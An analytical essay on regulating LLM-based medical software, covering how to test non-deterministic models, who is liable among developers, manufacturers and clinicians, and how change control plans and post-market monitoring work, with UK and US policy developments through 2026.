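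Newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, against 4.27 for a system using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need less editing. The researchers did not measure editing time or patient outcomes, and said they had not established clinical safety. Harvey and Pogose's rule that a maker must run a study before claiming to save time seems sound, since doctors' impressions of these tools have often been more favorable than the measured savings.

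### Non-determinism and sample size

Harvey and Pogose wanted a large study because MedGPT would be used for a wide range of patients and conditions. The non-determinism of LLMs does not make an even larger study necessary for measuring average accuracy.

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that the model gets case *i* right, and let *p* be the average of those chances over all the cases it might meet. If a tester picks a case at random and takes one output, the variance of the result is

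Var(*p<sub>i</sub>*) + E[*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)] = *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term reflects differences in difficulty between cases, and the second reflects variation in the model's answers to the same case. A deterministic model has only the first term, because it gets each case either always right or always wrong. Non-determinism shifts variance from the first term to the second and leaves the total the same. With *n* independent cases, the variance of average accuracy is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for both kinds of model. A model that is right 80% of the time, tested on 1,000 cases, has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

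But a model's average score can stay steady while many of its individual answers change. Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice*, put 335 exam questions to three models five times over three months in 2023. GPT-4 scored between 80% and 82% every time, but gave the same answer all five times to only 79% of the questions. A tester has to repeat each case to detect this variation. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Llama-2 gave the same answer every time to 81% of the questions and got only about half of them right.

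Newer models still sometimes change their answers between sessions. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* tested models including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their answers were consistent between sessions on 93% to 95% of single-choice questions, but on only 72% to 84% of multiple-choice ones.

Non-determinism can also increase the number of cases a study needs when software and doctors assess the same patients. Such a study is efficient because both tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so much of the variation cancels out when researchers compare them. Less of it cancels out if the model's mistakes are partly random. For example, if both are right 80% of the time and the correlation between their results falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the study needs 50% more cases for the same precision. Running the model several times on each case and averaging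 the results recovers some of the lost precision.

Comparing two versions of a model has the same problem. GPT-4 changed its answers to about 10% of Bertschmann and colleagues' questions from one attempt to the next, so some differences between an old version and a new one would be due to chance.

Testing for rare, serious errors requires the largest samples. If *n* independent outputs contain no serious error, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/*n*, a standard approximation called the rule of three. For 3,000 independent outputs, that bound is about 0.1%, which would still allow up to 1,000 serious errors in a million consultations. Ten outputs for each of 300 cases would not count as 3,000 independent ones, because an error the model makes consistently would be confined to a few cases.

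Small studies can easily miss such errors. In the Mass General Brigham study, the oncologists judged that 0.6% of drafts could risk a patient's death. At that rate, a test of 100 independent drafts would include no such drafts more than half the time.

### The 2023 verdict and newer evidence

Harvey and Pogose wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT and similar models "can not be used safely in medical practice in their current form". Their reasons included plausible-sounding misinformation, bias, security risks and missing documentation. They were judging the unmodified models of that year and thought a purpose-built product might eventually succeed.

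Models have since become better at diagnosis. DHInsights (2026) reported on a study in *Science* in which an LLM outperformed physicians and older models in several ways on tests of diagnostic reasoning.

There is less agreement about MedGPT's own task, listing the plausible diagnoses while information is incomplete. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that several models tested on 29 written cases were strong on the final diagnosis but persistently weak at producing and maintaining a broad enough list. A researcher who had used the same questions in February 2023 told Medical Economics that models had improved little at that task in three years. The researcher warned that a model could eventually reach the right diagnosis but delay a stroke patient's care by an hour while it worked through possibilities that should not have been on the list.

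Written and simulated cases leave much of Harvey and Pogose's standard untested. A simulated patient doesn't forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or leave before the test results come back. Test cases usually have a definite diagnosis, but many people who see a doctor have something minor, and a model that does well on the test cases might recommend unnecessary tests for these people. Comparing a model with physicians also cannot show whether a doctor would notice when the model's advice was wrong, or whether patients would be better off. A few hundred cases would provide little evidence about errors that occur once in a thousand consultations.

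The 2023 verdict is therefore partly out of date about what the models can do, but accuracy on test cases does not show that they are safe in practice. Peter Brodeur, who co-wrote the study that DHInsights covered, said nobody on the team was suggesting AI was ready to replace physicians. He thought the results justified testing the models prospectively, on patients as they come in for care.

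## Who answers for the model and how the rules handle change

A medical product built on an LLM usually involves at least four parties: a developer that trains the model, a company that builds the product, a hospital that buys it and a clinician who uses it. Device law places most of the duties on the company that builds the product, as its manufacturer. That company may know little about how the developer made the model, and may learn of a change to the model only when its product starts giving different results.

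### The model developer

In a 2023 article for Hardian Health on getting ChatGPT approved, Harvey and Pogose argued that the developer of a general chatbot could get into trouble just for letting people use it for medical questions. They cited Haupt and colleagues for the view that developers could be liable for medical misinformation. Clinicians who relied on a plausible but non-standard answer could also face litigation.

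Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. A search engine, for example, returns pages that others wrote, and each author is liable for their own page. Harvey and Pogose thought ChatGPT fell outside this protection because its developer does not disclose the training sources, and because ChatGPT is far more than "a passive transmitter of information provided by others".

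The point about disclosure is weak. The statute's test is who created or developed the content, and a chatbot with a published list of sources would still generate its own answers. The argument that a chatbot does more than transmit content is better, though it applies to some answers more than others. A chatbot is more like a search engine when it quotes a hospital's web page and links to it than when it writes its own paragraph about drug doses.

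Harvey and Pogose cited no court ruling on chatbot-generated text, so their conclusion is a legal argument about an unsettled question. Even if a developer had no Section 230 protection, an injured patient would still need a legal claim, such as negligence, and proof that the chatbot's answer caused the harm. Harvey and Pogose also wrote that Section 230 frees search engines from any regulatory burden over medical queries, which confuses liability with device regulation. Section 230 limits lawsuits over content, while search engines avoid device regulation because their makers give them no medical purpose.

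*AI in healthcare*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, points out that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A patient therefore has to bring a claim against a person or an organisation.

### Software of unknown provenance

A company that builds on another firm's model usually accesses it through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The model is then software of unknown provenance (SOUP) within the company's product. Harvey and Pogose argued that a manufacturer cannot claim to have mitigated all the risks if it cannot verify or validate such a component under IEC 62304.

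Suppose the maker of an AI scribe has tested that the scribe's notes include patients' allergies. The model's developer then releases an update that produces shorter answers, and the notes start to omit some allergies. If the scribe is a medical device, its maker has to find and correct the fault, even though the maker changed nothing.

In their article on scribes, also for Hardian Health, Harvey and Pogose called this a significant risk that could not be mitigated. That is too strong, because IEC 62304 allows SOUP if the manufacturer identifies each component, specifies what it must do and considers how its failure could cause harm. Device makers already use operating systems and open-source libraries that they did not write. They can usually decide when to update that software, but may not have that choice with a model on someone else's servers. Checks outside the model, such as the fixed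 rules in the imagined MedGPT, can catch some errors whatever version is running.

Harvey and Pogose recommended fine-tuning an open-source LLM, because the manufacturer could then control the version. They thought training a model from scratch would be even better, but unlikely. A manufacturer with its own copy can repeat old tests on exactly the same model, and nobody can withdraw it without notice. The manufacturer may still have no records of how the original developer trained the model, so having a copy only partly solves the provenance problem. The manufacturer also has to host and secure the model, and a fixed version keeps its faults and falls behind medical knowledge. A contract that guaranteed a fixed version and notice of withdrawal would offer some of the same protection, but wouldn't let the manufacturer inspect anything.

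Another reason they gave for avoiding commercial models was that the terms of companies such as OpenAI "explicitly prohibit medical use". They wrote this before April 2025, and it may no longer hold. OpenAI launched its own health product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, but that does not show what it allows its customers to build. A manufacturer would have to check that its own contract permits the stated use.

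### Whether approval was impossible

In 2023 Harvey and Pogose wrote that compliance was then "most likely impossible" for a medical LLM, though approval might be possible in future. They expected no approval for a system with an LLM at its core until a developer produced a model with the required documentation. A later approval would not prove them wrong about 2023, but it could show whether missing documentation was the real obstacle.

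UpDoc's diabetes software, which uses an LLM, appears to have received FDA clearance in December 2025 (K253281). The K means that the clearance came through the 510(k) route. Harvey and Pogose had thought an LLM-based device might need the slower De Novo route.

How much this clearance counts against their view depends on what the LLM does. If it only talks with patients while fixed rules determine the treatment, a reviewer can test the rules separately, and the LLM is not central to the medical decision. If the LLM chooses the treatment itself, the missing documentation was less of an obstacle than they thought. Either way, software for one disease is much easier to test than MedGPT, which would cover most of adult outpatient medicine.

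In Britain, a maker can also register an LLM product in class I without any outside approval. The National Commission, an independent advisory group the MHRA set up in September 2025, found that many AI devices were self-declared this way, which left limited understanding of their risks and benefits. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission thought some might need more oversight before use. Class I registration is therefore poor evidence that the maker of an LLM product has solved the problems Harvey and Pogose described.

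### The clinician in the loop

Most AI medical devices rely on a clinician to verify their outputs. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, published by Harvey's company, Hardian Health, argues that manufacturers now use this check to shift risk from their products to users. The article is credited to Ankeet Tanna, the Hardian consultant who also wrote about the FDA's 2026 guidance, rather than to Harvey.

Tanna's first concern is bias: clinicians who see the software's suggestion may be influenced by it, especially when short of time. Manufacturers often leave it unclear whether clinicians should rely on the output or assess the case independently, and clinicians may then be liable for acting on the software's errors. Over time, clinicians may lose the skills to check its output. Checking also adds to their workload, particularly when they use several tools with different limitations.

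Bias can cancel out an improvement in the model. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 2% of cases and clinicians catch 80% of those errors, so 0.4% of cases still go wrong. If a better model makes such errors in only 0.5% of cases, but clinicians come to trust it and catch only 20% of them, 0.4% of cases still go wrong.

MedGPT also relied on a doctor's judgement, as its suggestions were only meant to inform the doctor's own diagnosis. Harvey and Pogose advised makers to "temper" the intended use so that the product remained decision support and avoided the higher risk classes. Tanna criticises manufacturers for using clinicians to keep a low classification, and MedGPT is open to some of that criticism. In their article on scribes, Harvey and Pogose themselves quoted the MHRA's warning that a professional "may not have time to verify all summaries". But the doctor was not MedGPT's only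 safeguard, because its design also included a database check, rules to block excluded patients and a large clinical study.

There is still a good case for review, because a clinician can examine the patient, ask another question and notice something that is not in the record. In the Mass General Brigham study of draft replies, the risk oncologists identified came from sending drafts unedited, and a careful reader could have corrected them. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said patients wanted AI to support clinicians and not replace them, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Doctors could reduce the bias by writing down their own diagnosis before seeing the software's, but this would take some of the time the software is supposed to save.

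Tanna accepts that many products will still need a clinician in the loop, and wants manufacturers to design them around the clinician's work so that checking is not an extra step. A second option is to let software work in the background while people audit a sample of its results. Tanna's example is Oxipit, a Hardian client, whose class IIb tool reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' lists. Third, manufacturers could gather enough evidence to claim that clinicians can rely on the output directly, as Skin Analytics has done.

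These examples do not transfer easily to a general-purpose model. Whether a chest X-ray is normal is a narrow question, and an auditor can check the answer against the image. An LLM that answers any clinical question has no comparable set of easy cases to remove from a doctor's workload. The proposal about reliance would at least make responsibility clearer, because a manufacturer that says doctors can rely on its product would find it harder to blame a doctor for doing so.

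### Sharing responsibility

The Commission warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when AI goes wrong. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, welcomed the warning and agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. But she was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. In the United States, provider groups have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

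Clinicians' organisations stand to benefit from this outcome, and makers do not control everything. For example, a manufacturer cannot stop a hospital from using an adult product on a children's ward. Medical Protection's own principle, that responsibility should sit with those best able to control or mitigate a risk, would divide responsibility more widely. The model developer would answer for unannounced changes, the manufacturer for its claims and safety checks, and the hospital for where it uses the product. The clinician would answer for errors that a competent person could have noticed in the time available.

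The Commission proposed a similar "shared-responsibility model". It wanted contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff would not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also asked the health department to bring organisations together to make sure patients can get redress after poor care. According to MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) of a meeting in March, commissioners discussed accrediting hospitals that were ready to use AI, and noted that this should not reduce manufacturers' responsibilities.

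The recommendation on contracts covers the sale to the hospital but not the agreement between the manufacturer and the model developer, where the problem of unknown provenance begins. A manufacturer can promise to notify a hospital of every change only if the developer has promised to notify the manufacturer.

### Updates and change control plans

Harvey and Pogose wrote in 2023 that device rules did not allow continuous updating. MedGPT's developer would have updated the underlying LLM, and the system would also have used stored feedback to improve its own answers. Harvey and Pogose hoped that predetermined change control plans would help. A manufacturer agrees such a plan with the regulator in advance and can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as the intended use stays the same.

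According to the MHRA's March minutes, a plan specifies the planned modifications, how the manufacturer will carry them out and control them, and how it will assess their effects. For MedGPT, a plan might allow the manufacturer to add new clinical guidelines to the database each month. The manufacturer would rerun a fixed set of cases after every addition and restore the previous database if the results fell below an agreed limit. The plan would not cover extending the intended use to children.

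These plans suit changes that the manufacturer controls. They are much less useful when a third-party developer alters its model without notice, because the manufacturer cannot describe the change in advance or test it before patients are affected. A plan therefore needs version control to work. A manufacturer using a fixed model could propose to replace it with a newer one after specified tests, although a regulator might decide that a completely different model was too large a change.

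Small permitted changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows each new version to be one percentage point less accurate than the previous one. After five updates, the product could be five points less accurate than the one the regulator approved, even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the approved one as well as the previous one would prevent this.

The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. Britain's MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, but did not appear to have published it by early that month. The Commission had concluded that identifying and checking every change before a device goes on sale would become increasingly impractical, and that the current framework made good maintenance difficult. At the March meeting, commissioners asked whether a plan could cover a whole category of technology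 and what performance data regulators would see.

### Monitoring billions of outputs

Manufacturers also have to monitor devices after sale. Harvey and Pogose asked readers to imagine auditing "potentially billions of input/output pairs forever" and acting on every error. They also mentioned sampled audits, which would be far more practical. The necessary size of a random sample depends mainly on how rare an error the manufacturer wants to find, and very little on whether the product has generated a million outputs or a billion.

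Rare errors still take a lot of work to find. By the rule of three, a manufacturer needs a random sample of about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000. At five minutes each, checking them would take 2,500 hours. If the underlying model changes halfway through, the earlier results may not apply to the new version.

Accurx, which makes a scribe, told Healthcare Management that it reviews a random sample of notes every month for accuracy and safety. If a sample contained 200 notes, it would have only about an 18% chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 notes. Monthly audits are better at finding common faults. Auditors also need a recording or a memory of the consultation, because without either, a note that leaves out a symptom can look fine.

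Automatic checks and complaints can direct auditors to suspicious cases, but both can miss errors that look plausible. In a summary on its website, Hardian Health says regulators and academics agree that AI devices need real-time monitoring after sale, and asks whether anyone is doing it. In the Commission's research, 65% of respondents said more needed to be done on surveillance.

The Commission recommended more regular performance reports, clearer ways for manufacturers to report declining performance, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report safety problems to the MHRA. It also wanted fines for manufacturers that fail to meet their legal duties. Commissioners had earlier agreed that building surveillance into change control plans should be considered. For an LLM device, this could mean checking more outputs after each update and reversing the update if serious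 errors increased.

The results of the AI Airlock's third phase, which covers the monitoring of devices in use, will inform future MHRA guidance, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

### What Britain has committed to

The government accepted the Commission's recommendations, but accepting them did not change the law. The MHRA will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. The Commission wanted an updated definition of a medical device to make this clearer, and a new definition could affect general-purpose models as well as scribes.

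The government will also explore staged authorisation, under which some hospitals could use promising tools earlier, with extra safeguards, while manufacturers collect more evidence. A full plan covering all the recommendations is due by spring 2027 (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). Staged authorisation could help with evidence that is hard to obtain before sale, such as how often doctors notice a model's mistakes. It would also expose patients to a product before that evidence was complete, so hospitals would need to be able to stop using it quickly.

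Hardian Health introduces its article on the Commission and the government's response by saying that the British device framework has changed little since Brexit. It calls reform "much-needed" but leaves open whether the government's acceptance will bring it about.

American policy is also unfinished. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its August discussion paper, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). At a Boston conference in October, British and American regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.
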